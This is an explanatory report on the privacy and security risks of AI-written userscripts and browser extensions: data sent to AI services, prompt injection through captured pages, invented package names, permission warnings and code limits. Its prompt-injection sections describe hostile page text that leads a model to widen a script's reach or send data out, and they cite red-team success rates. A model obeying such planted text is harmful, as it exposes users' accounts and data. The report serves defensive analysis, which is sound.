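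According to NextByte's *Privacy Policy* (updated March 2026), Tweeks sends the open tab's HTML, visible text and DOM elements to outside AI services. On a bank page, these could include the user's name, account number and the people they pay. A health page might contain test results, and a work page might contain customers' details that an employee has no right to share. The policy does not mention removing such details before they are sent.

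According to the policy, the AI services process the data, but it is "not permanently stored by them". This is a weaker promise than jmadeano's in the November 2025 launch thread, where he wrote that the company's agreements with model providers barred them from training on the data or retaining it. Those agreements may still be in force, but the policy doesn't mention training by the AI services, and its wording would allow them to keep a page for a month.

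NextByte also keeps users' requests and scripts on its own servers, linked to their accounts. A request such as "highlight payments to my oncologist" discloses an illness even without any page text. Scripts stay private unless the user shares them, but the policy lets NextByte use them to improve the service and share examples in its library. When a commenter objected to a similar clause in that thread, jmadeano replied that the company hadn't acted on the clause and that it was "probably best to remove it".

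Some tools can access more than the page. Tampersloth (2026), another extension that writes scripts with AI, lists page storage, network traffic and cookies, including HttpOnly ones, among the data it may access when a user's request calls for it. Users choose which AI company it connects to. If the extension sent that company a session cookie, the cookie could be used to get into the user's account, which is a greater risk than sending a copy of one page.

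### Text that the model takes as an instruction

A model receives the user's request and the captured page as one stream of text. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, explain that it has no reliable way to separate instructions from data. This makes prompt injection possible. If a stranger put text on the page telling the model to widen the match rule or send the figures to another site, the model might do so while writing the monthly total. An email or a forum post has much more room for such text than a payment reference does.

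The harm could last longer than that of an ordinary prompt injection. A browser agent that follows hostile text does harm during one task, but a userscript would repeat the harm on every visit, even after the hostile text was removed from the page. The woman would have no reason to suspect anything, because the total would still appear.

When a commenter asked about harmful scripts, jmadeano answered that a script needs `GM_xmlhttpRequest` in its grant line to make web requests, so the grant line should alert the user to unexpected behaviour. Users can also read the code. Neither check helps a non-programmer much, and code in a page can generally send data out without that grant.

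Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million items on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for text that people cannot see on the page but AI agents receive. They found 2,281 cases, or 16 per million, close to the 13 per million pages an earlier study found on the open web. Most were harmless, such as notes projects had left for their own agents. Only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, about one in 3.3 million items. In one, an apparently ordinary bug report contained a hidden instruction to expose an access token. When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks on five models, the attacks succeeded against one small, fast model in 19% of cases. None succeeded after the researchers removed the hidden comments.

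### How often do these attacks work?

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from real web pages and tried them on seven models that were carrying out tasks for a user. The injections worked in at most 4% of tasks with their original wording. The researchers then let an automated attacker see why each attempt had failed and revise the text, up to 64 times. The last two columns of the table below separate attacks that only had to change the model's answer from attacks that had to change something in an application, such as a file or message.

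| Model | Original wording | After revision | Revised, to change the answer | Revised, to change an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
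| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

A script is a kind of answer, so the higher rates for changing answers may be more relevant here. But a stranger who leaves text on a bank page can't normally see how the woman's assistant reacts to it. The revised rates apply to an attacker who can practise on the same model, while the original rates apply to text that nobody has tuned to it. Chen and colleagues didn't test the revised attacks on the newest models in their study, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

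Being able to recognise an injection doesn't help a model much either. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed one, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in a separate test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages. This is much higher than its 2.1% in the table, probably because this test counted any sign that the model had followed the injection, while the table's test counted only cases where the attacker's whole goal was achieved.

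Attacks on coding agents have also succeeded in tests. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), researchers planted instructions in emails, files and web pages. The attacks succeeded in 23.3% of 30 cases against OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and in 16.7% against Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code also completed fewer of the user's own tasks (36.7%, compared with 70% for Codex), so it may sometimes have avoided an attack by getting less done.

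The way a person phrases a request may also affect whether an attack works. In one task in *Beyond the Payload* (2026), agents had to set up a project whose configuration file contained a hostile instruction. The attack worked in 25% of runs for Codex with GPT-5.5 and 5.6% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates rose to 32.5% and 14.3% when the request was vague and full of typing errors, but the rate for Codex fell to 12.5% when the request was terse and equally incomplete. Each figure seems to come from only about 40 runs, so some of these differences could be chance.

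*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. None of its hand-written browser attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. No attack succeeded in further tests on Sonnet 4.6 either, even when the system prompt told the model to follow instructions on the page. However, the main comparison had only 16 valid attacks per model, and a true success rate as high as 17% could produce no successes in 16 attempts.

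No published test seems to have measured whether a hostile page can change the userscript that a model writes from it. ChromeSecBench includes requests for code that changes pages, such as an extension that adds email templates to Gmail, but Liu and colleagues gave the models descriptions rather than captured pages. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by planting instructions in copies of ordinary pages, requesting scripts, and checking whether the match rules, grants and outside addresses differ from those in scripts made from clean copies.

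Until someone runs such a test, the best guess is that attacks on ordinary users are rare but that a determined attacker would often succeed. If the woman gives a chatbot invented rows instead of her bank page, she keeps both her own transactions and strangers' text out of the request.

That doesn't protect her if the assistant searches the web for help. Jha and colleagues describe a related attack, context poisoning, in which the hostile text contains no instructions. It may just be plausible but insecure code that the model copies.

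### Libraries from elsewhere

An assistant may use a library, which is ready-made code for common jobs, instead of writing everything itself. An extension usually includes a copy of the library in its folder. The copy doesn't change by itself, so it can't become malicious later, but it also doesn't get security fixes. A userscript can instead load a library from an outside address with an `@require` line. Unless that line has a hash, whoever controls the address can change what the script does.

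*An Empirical Study of JavaScript Inclusion Security Issues in Chrome Extensions* (Guan, 2025) found that 21.88% of 36,324 extensions used an outdated version of at least one of ten common libraries with a known vulnerability. The data are from 2018 and 2021–22 and don't show how many of these extensions were successfully attacked. Dangerous outside addresses were much rarer, with 22 cases given in the abstract and 33 in the main text. Two cases involved an expired domain that an attacker could have bought. Chrome now bans extensions from running code fetched from outside, which should make such cases rarer still, but the ban doesn't apply to userscripts.

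Assistants can recommend outdated libraries because their training data are old. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, tested two older GPT models and two based on Llama 3.1 with questions from programmers. Depending on the model, 4.6% to 7.0% of the outside resources the models recommended, such as libraries, were versions with known vulnerabilities. Another 13% to 23% were missing from the given address, which would probably just break the script. More seriously, 1.7% to 3.4% of the domains were invented or had expired, and an attacker could register such a domain and supply any code. Newer models may do better, but nobody seems to have repeated this test on them.

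### Packages that do not exist

Programmers often install libraries as packages from a public registry, usually npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes generate names for packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register one of those names and wait for people to install the package.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models in April 2026 and checked the package names they mentioned against the live registries in November. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the names did not exist. For JavaScript the range was 1.67% to 2.93%, and about 1% or fewer of the JavaScript answers contained an invented name. An earlier study of models from 2024 found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones across Python and JavaScript.

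Attackers seem slow to use these names. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others. Some people also register such names to keep attackers from using them.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that 21 of the 606 distinct JavaScript packages named in code from real chatbot conversations, about 3.5%, did not exist. Thirteen of the 21 appeared only once, so the share of all code with an invented package was probably smaller.

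The risk is much higher when the user supplies the wrong package name. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with a request for help using a nonexistent npm package, and 16 went along with it. In another case, a model described a nonexistent package for making text from users safe to display and attributed it to Microsoft. A non-programmer who half-remembers a name from a forum could easily make such a request, and would probably find the Microsoft label reassuring.

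Most of this research applies only indirectly to userscripts, because they don't normally install npm packages. But some services let a script load files from npm packages through a web address. Li and Gao found that models invented packages in these addresses too, with counts ranging from 24 for GPT-4o-mini to 200 for one of the Llama-based models. A userscript with one of these addresses in its `@require` line would fail until someone registered the package name, and would then run that person's code. In the monthly total script, any outside address would be a bad sign.

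The risk can be more direct if a coding agent builds the extension on the user's computer. The agent may install packages as it works, and a malicious package could run on that computer, outside the browser's protections.

### Two audits of the same instructions

Automated tools raised both concerns when they reviewed a skill (a published set of instructions for an AI agent) for writing Tampermonkey scripts. The skill tells the agent to open the page the user wants to change, inspect it and write a script. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *tampermonkey-script* (2026) warns that a malicious page could trick the agent into writing a harmful userscript, and that the skill doesn't tell the agent to ignore instructions on the page. Snyk's *tampermonkey-script* (2026) raises the same problem and objects to an example that loads the jQuery library through `@require`. The example requests a fixed version of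 jQuery, which makes a later change to the code less likely, but the script still depends on an outside server.

Gen Agent Trust Hub rated the skill "Safe" and Snyk rated its risk "Medium" in audits dated the same day in April. Both ratings are automated opinions, and neither audit reports an attempt to attack the skill. Someone who can't read code would probably go by the rating, which here depended on which audit they opened.

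## Do warnings help people who cannot read the code?

Most people who build software by prompting an AI already know that the code can be faulty, so a warning that only repeats this is of little use. Non-programmers need a way to judge the code, and "review this code before use" doesn't give them one. A warning that names the websites and data involved looks more helpful, because people can compare it with what they know about their own accounts. The evidence for this is indirect and comes mostly from research on permission prompts.

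### What non-programmers know and do

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by prompting: 54 non-coders, 54 novices and 54 professional developers. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The non-coders had no formal programming training or professional experience, though some may have been able to read a little code. About half of the non-coders had used AI for small scripts or automation.

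Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the median answers.

| Statement | Non-coders | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I trust the code even when I don't fully understand it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
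| After an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The groups differed significantly only on the last two statements. Non-coders were about as likely as professionals to agree that AI-written code can hide problems, but they were more likely to ask the AI again after an error and more likely to give up because they couldn't understand the code.

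Oddly, the non-coders also agreed that they tested or reviewed code carefully. Because the statement covered both testing and reviewing, someone like the woman with the monthly total could honestly agree with it after running a script and looking at the result. Some people may also have overstated how careful they were.

About 45% of professionals told the researchers that they "always" checked code before using it. The only people who answered "never" were non-coders.

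Coding practice seems to explain much of this. Once the researchers accounted for how much people used AI tools and how much they coded without them, the differences between the groups were no longer significant. People who did more coding without AI also checked AI-written code more often, and 46% of the non-coders never coded without AI.

The statements were about quality in general, not security. Someone may expect a script to break without realising that it could read a password, so the survey doesn't show that non-coders understand the risks of code in a logged-in browser.

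An earlier study, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), collected accounts of vibe coding from 101 blogs, articles and other informal sources. Of 132 accounts about checking, 36% described skipping it, 29% testing or editing the code by hand, 18% trusting the code without checking, and 10% leaving the checks to the AI. These figures don't show how common each habit is, because the researchers looked for people who accepted code with little testing and excluded experienced developers who reviewed it critically.

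Asking the AI to check its own work seems to be common. In the 2026 survey, the median response to a statement about asking the AI to find or fix its own mistakes was 4 in all three groups. A non-programmer may have no other way to check the code. Self-checking can catch some problems, but Patir's team found that models often fail to apply security rules they have learned.

The survey also included an open question about what would make AI-written code easier or safer to use. People most often wanted it to be more reliable. One respondent asked for "clear explanations of what the code does" and automatic warnings about bugs. Safety and privacy came up least often of the four main themes, so an assistant probably can't rely on users to ask about them.

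### Are people overconfident?

The best-known evidence of overconfidence is now old. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people short programming tasks. Of the participants, 33 had access to an early OpenAI coding model and 14 did not. All had some programming knowledge, and most were students.

People with the AI generally wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe that it was secure. One task was to write a function that could open files in only one folder. Four of the 33 people with the AI wrote a secure version, compared with four of the 14 without it. Among people with the AI, those who wrote insecure versions trusted it much more than those who wrote secure ones.

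In another task, the AI often suggested libraries whose own documentation warned that they were insecure. Many participants accepted the code without checking its security. One participant got an error because the code didn't load a library it needed. They added the library, tested that the code worked and submitted it. Warnings in documentation do little for people who can get the code working without reading them.

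Other experiments don't show a consistent effect of AI assistance on security. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 159 developers, mostly freelancers, built part of a website with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. On a security scale of 0 to 5, working solutions averaged 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one, but the differences were not statistically significant. The paper also describes an experiment with 58 students in which AI made little difference, and one with 25 people in which it seemed to help on a harder task.

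Developers may have become less trusting of AI-written code since Perry's experiment. Only about a quarter of those surveyed in *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI* (Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya, 2025) were confident in it. Perry's result is therefore weak evidence about how developers see today's assistants, and it is not direct evidence about people who can't program.

The experiment by Jost and colleagues is better evidence on general cautions, because they told every participant to pay attention to security. The average score was still only about 2 out of 5. Depending on the group, 66% to 85% of the working solutions had the kind of flaw that would let a stranger's payment reference run as code in the bank script. Every group got the instruction, so we can't rule out that it helped somewhat, but it was clearly not enough, even for people who write code for a living.

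More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, although the paper gives two different figures for the size of this effect. One participant trusted Gemini's code because they were "not knowledgeable enough about security" to tell whether it was insecure, and most non-programmers couldn't tell either.

In one study cited in a 2025 review by Fawzy and colleagues, people without formal training often missed errors in AI-written code even after an explicit warning to look for them. In another, students in a first computer science course succeeded in only 32.5% of tasks that tested whether they understood AI-written code. If people who are learning to program have this much trouble, "review this code" is not realistic advice for someone who cannot program.

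### Do people notice and understand permission prompts?

Browser extensions offer a better test of specific warnings, because browsers have long shown people what an extension can access. *Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions* (Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 353 people who used extensions. When shown Chrome's permission dialogue, only 34.8% remembered having seen it or a similar one. Of those, 68% said it had influenced their decision to install an extension, which is about a quarter of the whole sample. People's memories of their own decisions also aren't very reliable.

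Many participants didn't understand how much an extension could do. Just over half thought an extension could read usernames and passwords and store them elsewhere. Only about one in ten thought an ad blocker could read their passwords, although 85% of the sample used one. People seemed to judge an extension by its purpose. They knew that password managers handle passwords but didn't realise that an ad blocker has much the same access. A non-programmer could easily make the same mistake about a script that "just adds up payments".

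The researchers then showed each participant the dialogue from Chrome, Firefox or Safari and asked again what the extension could do. They scored the answers from −5 to 5 on five things that the permissions allowed, such as replacing adverts or changing a social media password. The average rose from 1.69 to 2.05, though some of this small improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice. 30% of participants still scored zero or less.

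The comparison between browsers is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the dialogues at random:

| Dialogue | Wording about web pages | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Read and change all data on the websites you visit | 2.60 |
| Firefox | Access your data for all websites | 2.16 |
| Safari | Read sensitive information, including passwords, phone numbers and credit cards, on all web pages | 1.29 |

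Safari's wording was the most concrete, and the researchers had expected examples to help. People who saw it recognised that the extension could read passwords, but they were less likely than the others to realise that it could do things the warning didn't list, such as replacing links to products. Kariryaa and colleagues concluded that the examples had narrowed people's idea of what was possible. A specific warning should therefore also make clear how far the access extends.

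Results from phones were worse. Kariryaa's team cites a 2012 study of Android permissions in which 17% of people in a laboratory paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. In the study's online survey, only 3% correctly answered every question about what the permissions meant.

People may also stop reading a prompt they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem* (Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 100 million Chrome installations that found people often ignore websites' requests for their location or for permission to send notifications. Habituation could explain this, but so could a lack of interest from the start.

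Explanations can still change what people decide. Elbitar and colleagues looked at the messages websites show to explain why they want access to a camera, microphone or location, or permission to send notifications. They compared these messages with Chrome's records of how users responded. People granted requests more often when the website gave any explanation. The rate was 18% higher with positively worded messages and 41% higher with overlays covering the page. The researchers didn't assign the messages at random, so other differences between the websites may account for part of these increases.

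The websites' explanations were meant to get people to say yes, and they seem to have worked. An assistant could have the same effect by accident. For example, it might tell the woman to turn on "Allow User Scripts" and add cheerfully that this is a normal step that will let her see her monthly total. Chrome warns her to continue only if she knows what she is doing, but the assistant's reassurance gives her a reason to ignore the warning.

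The guards against pasting code into the console are harder to miss, because the browser blocks the paste until the user types a phrase. But noticing a warning doesn't help someone judge the code, and none of the studies above tested these guards.

### Two warnings for the monthly total

An assistant could put a general caution above the bank script:

> AI wrote this code, and it may contain mistakes. Please review it carefully before you use it.

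The woman probably knows the first part of the warning and can't do the second. The same warning would also apply to a version of the script that ran on every website she opened, so it doesn't help her tell the two versions apart.

A specific warning could look like this:

> This script will run on your bank's transaction page while you are logged in. It reads the dates and amounts and adds a line with the monthly total. It is not meant to send your data anywhere, but any script on this page could also read other pages on your bank's site, record what you type and send requests in your name. If you don't want to take that risk, you can download your transactions and add them up in a spreadsheet instead.

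She can judge this without reading JavaScript. With the broad match rule, an accurate warning would have to begin, "This script will run on almost every website you open, including your email and your work accounts." She would have good reason to ask why a script that adds up bank payments needs her email. If the script had `GM_xmlhttpRequest`, the warning should also mention that the script could fetch pages from other sites where she is logged in.

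The warning has a second paragraph because of the Safari result. If the warning mentioned only dates and amounts, she might conclude that the script couldn't reach anything else. Kariryaa's participants mostly preferred longer descriptions that stated the full access and gave examples such as banking and email. The researchers didn't test whether people understood those descriptions better. Fewer people may read a long warning to the end, so it makes sense to put the websites in the first sentence.

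A specific warning could do more harm than a vague one if it is wrong. If the same model writes both the script and the warning, the warning may describe what the script was supposed to do instead of what it does. A prompt injection in the captured page could also affect both. A userscript manager or AI customisation tool could avoid part of this problem by taking the list of websites directly from the match rule, which determines where the script starts. It is much harder to establish where the data goes, because almost any code in a page can try to send data out. Unless something other than the model has checked the sentence about sending data, the woman should trust it less than the one about where the script runs.

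Timing probably matters too. Elbitar's team cites research on phones suggesting that people understand a permission request better when it follows something they have just done. Kariryaa and colleagues suggest showing an extension's permissions both during installation and when the user first opens a page. For the bank script, that would mean a message on the bank's site just before the script first runs, when the woman can see which account is involved. A chatbot can't show that message if she pastes the code into Tampermonkey. It should instead put the warning before the code, because she may never read one at the end of a long answer.

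Coding tools that do more on their own leave fewer chances to warn the user. Jha and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy for coding systems. At the second-lowest, a person decides whether to copy each piece of code, while at the second-highest, the person approves only the finished result. A tool that writes and installs a script in one step may leave only one chance to explain what the script can access.

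The studies discussed here don't record what current assistants say when someone asks for a userscript, so we don't know which of these warnings people usually get. It would be useful to know whether assistants warn more strongly about a script for a bank's website than about one that hides a sidebar, because identical warnings wouldn't help users tell which script is riskier.

### Does a warning just move the blame?

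Some researchers object that warnings make users responsible for something they can't control. Georgia Tech quotes Li, who studied how extensions collect private data: "I don't believe individual users should have to bear the burden". Li argues that users may not have the technical knowledge to find out what is happening. The researchers would rather companies such as Google set stricter rules for extensions or enforce existing ones more widely.

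An extension developer made a similar argument in *Why Mozilla shouldn't copy Chrome's permission prompt for extensions* (2016). Mozilla was already reviewing extensions, so the developer thought Firefox could simply tell people that Mozilla had made sure an extension did what its maker claimed.

This is a good argument about extension stores, but nobody reviews a private userscript. The assistant is the only party that can be expected to know what the code does. That gives the company behind the assistant more reason to make the code safe. Telling the user to review the code doesn't remove that responsibility, especially if the company knows the user can't.

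Too many warnings can also make each one less effective. In their 2025 review, Fawzy and colleagues recommend that coding tools continuously remind users about quality, especially users without formal experience. This could easily backfire, given how often people ignore permission prompts. Someone who sees the same warning on a script that changes a font and on one that reads a bank account may stop reading it. The review's other suggestions, such as automatic checks and step-by-step explanations, look more promising because they give the user new information.

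Warnings can also frighten people away from harmless software. After completing the survey by Kariryaa and colleagues, one participant wrote, "I am now scared of browser extensions". The woman may be worse off if a warning scares her away from a narrow script and she installs a stranger's budgeting extension instead.

The best reply to these objections is that a warning can work when it comes with a real choice. The spreadsheet in the second sample warning lets the woman get her total without running new code on her bank's website. For another script, the choice might be whether it runs on one website or all of them. Users can make either choice without understanding the code, because they only have to decide how much access the result is worth.

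There is some indirect support for this. The results from Elbitar's team suggest that a message's wording and design can change many people's decisions, although the websites were pushing people to give access. By contrast, the 2016 post describes a Chrome extension that lost users when an update required new permissions. Chrome disabled the extension until the user approved them, and according to the post a significant percentage of users never did. The developer reasonably saw this as a problem, because people lost an extension they wanted. But it also shows that a prompt can keep code from running even when people ignore it, if the code stays off until they agree.

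A specific prompt that offers a real choice can still fail. One Waze user thought they might have clicked "allow once" when Tampermonkey showed a prompt about a server whose name may have meant nothing to them. The request would have been easier to judge if the dialogue had explained that a map-editing script was trying to send data to a site unrelated to Waze.

The most useful experiment would give non-programmers a script with far more access than it needs and compare what they do after a general caution, a specific warning or no warning. The studies here measure memory, understanding or clicks on other kinds of prompts, not whether people reject a bad userscript. Until someone runs that experiment, an assistant has good reason to give specific warnings for scripts that reach sensitive accounts and to leave out cautions the user can't act on. It should still write a narrow match rule first,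 because that protects users even if they never read the warning.

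## Can the assistant limit what its code is able to do?

An assistant can limit its code in several ways besides a narrow match rule. In its Chrome for Developers documentation, Google advises extension developers to request access only to the functions and websites they need, because this limits what an attacker can exploit. The same advice applies to a script with one user. A limit is more useful if the browser or the userscript manager enforces it, because it then holds even when the code is faulty or malicious. Without that enforcement, the user has to trust the assistant.

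| Limit | What enforces it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Style rules only, no JavaScript | The browser, if the user installs them as a style sheet | Hiding or disguising parts of the page |
| A match rule for one site | The browser or the manager | The user's whole account on that site |
| No special functions | The manager | Everything the site's own code can do |
| No network requests or outside code | Nothing, for the most part | Data can leave through the page |
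| Access only after a click | The browser, for some extensions | Everything on the page after the click |
| A separate browser profile | The browser | Any account the user logs in to there |

These limits range from style rules, the strongest, to the ban on network requests, the weakest. Requiring a click and using a separate browser profile both depend partly on the user's habits, but a separate profile can protect the user's other accounts even when a script's header lets it run on far too many sites.

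### Style rules instead of code

Websites use a language called CSS to set their colours, sizes and layout. An assistant can hide a sidebar, enlarge the text or darken a page with CSS alone. One commenter in jmadeano's launch thread had GPT build an extension that cleaned up Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube mostly this way. Researchers have built tools around the same idea. *Injectra* (Sun, 2026) describes one called Stylette, which lets people say in ordinary language how they want a page to look.

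A userscript can add CSS rules to a page, but it is JavaScript, and a non-programmer can't tell whether it does anything else. An extension whose manifest lists a style sheet and no scripts gives the browser no code to run. Pasting the CSS rules into Stylus, an extension that stores them, has much the same effect.

Style rules can't press buttons or submit forms, but they can hide a bank's fraud warning. They can also load pictures from other servers, which may reveal a little about the page. They can't add up payments, so the woman's monthly total needs JavaScript.

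### Keeping the code on one site

The user can set the match rule without relying on the assistant. Violentmonkey lets users enter their own list of addresses and switch off the script's own match lines, and Tampermonkey has similar settings. Someone who can't read the code can still enter their bank's address, and the manager will then start the script only there, whatever the assistant wrote.

Some scripts, like jmadeano's timer, have to run on many sites. An `@exclude` line keeps such a script off named addresses even if the match rule covers them, so the assistant could exclude the user's bank and email sites. This is weaker than a narrow match rule because it protects only the sites somebody remembered to list.

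A product can block some sites by default for all its users. According to Tweeks' *Changelog* (2026), Tweeks has blocked protected sites by default since March 2026 and lets users allow them one by one. This is a sensible default, although the changelog doesn't list the protected sites. If a user's bank is among them, the user would have to override the block to get a monthly total from it.

### Why `@grant none` does not isolate a script

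The line `@grant none` restricts a script less than its name suggests, because it removes only the manager's special functions. It also turns off the manager's sandbox, according to the current documentation of Tampermonkey, Violentmonkey and ScriptCat.

A userscript manager's sandbox mainly protects the script, and the special functions it holds, from the website's code. The name causes confusion because "sandbox" usually means something that protects everything outside it. A script inside a userscript manager's sandbox can still read and change the page. Tampermonkey lets a script request one of three levels of access to its surroundings, and even the lowest includes the whole DOM (the browser's working copy of the page). Turning the sandbox on would therefore not protect the woman's bank page from her script.

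A script with no special functions can still use ordinary browser functions. Greasespot Wiki's *@grant* points out that it can save data using the page's own storage. The page also suggests a library that imitates Greasemonkey's functions, which the script loads from an outside address with no hash. A header that combines `@grant none` with a line loading that library appears to restrict the script but still lets in outside code.

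### Why code in a page can usually send data out

A web page constantly contacts servers, for example to load pictures. The address of a picture can contain text, so a script that can read the page and add a picture to it can send what it has read to a server. A script can use links and forms in a similar way. Tampermonkey's `@connect` list doesn't prevent any of this, because it applies only to `GM_xmlhttpRequest`.

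The website's content security policy may block some of these routes. Chrome also lets a userscript manager set a policy for the separate world in which userscripts can run. But an assistant can't rely on that policy, because no Tampermonkey header line turns one on and Tampermonkey runs scripts in the page's main world by default.

Even if a policy blocked every outside address, a script could still use the site's own features. It could send an email from a mail site or message a stranger on a social network. Browser rules can't easily distinguish such messages from ones the user meant to send.

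"No network requests" is therefore mostly a promise, but it is still worth making because it gives a checker something simple to look for. If a script that adds up payments contains any web address, somebody should ask why.

The ban on outside code is a little easier to check, since a `@require` line is visible in the header. The assistant can often avoid libraries in a short script. If the script needs one, Tampermonkey supplies copies of the libraries jQuery and JSZip, which a script can load without contacting an outside server. For any other library, the assistant should add a hash.

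### Clicks and separate profiles

An extension can ask for the `activeTab` permission instead of permanent access to websites. According to Chrome for Developers, the extension then gets access to the open tab only when the user invokes it, for example by clicking its button. The access ends when the user goes to another site or closes the tab. Chrome shows no warning about this permission at installation.

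An extension that gets access to a site only when the user clicks its button suits jobs that a person does now and then. If the woman used an extension like this to calculate her monthly total, it could do nothing in her mail unless she clicked the button there. On the bank's site, one click would give it access until she left the site, so she would be approving more than a single calculation.

Userscripts have a weaker version of this. Tampermonkey can run a script only when the user picks it from the right-click menu, but it then ignores the script's `@include` and `@exclude` lines, so a click on the wrong page could run it there. An assistant could instead have the script add a button to the page, but the script is already running by the time the button appears, and only its own code makes it wait. Page Proxy, a small script tool, has a better default. According to its *Permissions*, no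 script runs automatically when a page loads until the user has allowed it to on that website.

A browser profile has its own cookies, logins and extensions. If the user creates a new profile, installs the userscript manager only there and logs in to just one site, even a script that matches every site can use only that login. *Unlocking WebRTC for End User Driven Innovation* (2025), which describes an extension for customising video-call websites, recommends a separate profile for this reason and advises against ordinary browsing in it. The user should also leave browser sync off, since it could copy saved passwords or other extensions into the new profile.

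A separate profile would protect the woman's mail and work accounts from her script, but not her bank account. Switching windows is inconvenient, and the protection ends if she gets tired of it and logs in to everything in one profile. Firefox has a lighter option called containers, which keep separate logins in different tabs of the same window. Tampermonkey's `@run-in` line can confine a script to chosen containers.

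### Saving an order history

Suppose a man wants a spreadsheet of everything he has bought from one online shop. The shop shows ten orders per page and has no export button. An assistant could write either of these versions:

| | Broad version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| Match rule | `*://*/*` | `https://shop.example/orders*` |
| Special functions | `GM_xmlhttpRequest`, `GM_download`, `GM_setValue` | None |
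| Domains it may contact with `GM_xmlhttpRequest` | All, through `@connect *` | None |
| Outside code | A spreadsheet library | None |
| Permissions if written as an extension | `downloads`, `storage` and access to all websites | `activeTab` and `scripting` |

The narrow version adds a "Save orders" button to the orders page. When he clicks it, the script reads the date, description and price of each order, then requests the next page of orders. It needs no special function for this because that page is on the same site. When it has read all the orders, it writes them to a comma-separated text file, which any spreadsheet program can open. Ordinary web pages can offer such a file for download, so the script doesn't need `GM_download` either.

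If written as an extension, the narrow version would do the same work after the user clicks its toolbar button. The `scripting` permission lets it put code into the page, and `activeTab` allows this only after that click. Chrome for Developers' *permissions list* gives the warnings that permissions trigger, and it shows none for `activeTab`.

The broad version includes more than this request needs. It could produce a properly formatted spreadsheet, remember which orders it had already saved and work at other shops. An assistant might write it to be helpful, or because it copied a header from a larger script. Some of the extras also make failure more likely. For example, `GM_download` fails if the user hasn't turned the feature on, hasn't given Tampermonkey the browser's download permission or hasn't listed the file type.

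If the shop kept its invoices at a separate address, such as `invoices.shop.example`, the narrow version couldn't read them. The assistant could then add `GM_xmlhttpRequest` and a `@connect` line for that one address. In Tampermonkey, the script would need the user's approval to contact anywhere else with that function.

The narrow version still has full access to his shop account. It could read his home address and might be able to place an order with a saved card. It could also contain a mistake. Sellers write the product descriptions, and a spreadsheet program may treat text that begins with an equals sign as a formula, so the script should mark every description as plain text. Since he needs the file only once, the simplest further protection is to delete the script afterwards.

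### Limits built into the product

An AI customisation tool can enforce limits that a chatbot can only recommend. According to Tweeks, which is one such tool, the generated script runs in the page's main world, an isolated world serves as a "security bridge", and a background script coordinates the rest. This keeps the extension's privileged functions out of the page, and Tweeks checks a script's grant lines before letting it use those functions.

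This design protects the special functions better than the page. The script can still read and change whatever the site shows, and the bridge has to check that a request comes from the script and not from the site's own code.

Some functions are narrow. Tweeks adds seven functions of its own, in five permission groups, for jobs such as showing notifications or running text through an AI model. Its email function sends messages only to the signed-in user's own address, so a script can use it for a price alert but not to mail the user's orders to a stranger. This limit works better than a general permission to send email, because the user doesn't have to judge the recipient.

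jmadeano explained in November 2025 that the Tweeks extension had to hold every permission any of its scripts might need, because Chrome couldn't give permissions to a single userscript. Since June 2026, Tweeks has asked new users for access to the clipboard, downloads and notifications only when a script needs it. Outside AI tools that connect to Tweeks can only read until the user allows full control, but they can read the contents of open tabs, which may be private.

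Other tools limit the code itself. The video-call extension in *Unlocking WebRTC* has a strict mode that restricts functions from outside sources to a very limited set of programming constructs. The paper concludes that this prevents any malicious behaviour, but that holds only if the permitted constructs are harmless in every combination. Sun describes a research system called Jelly, which turns a user's request into changes to a structured model of the task's data and builds the interface from that model. Such a system can be much safer because it offers fewer actions, but it works only in software designed for it, not on a bank's existing website.

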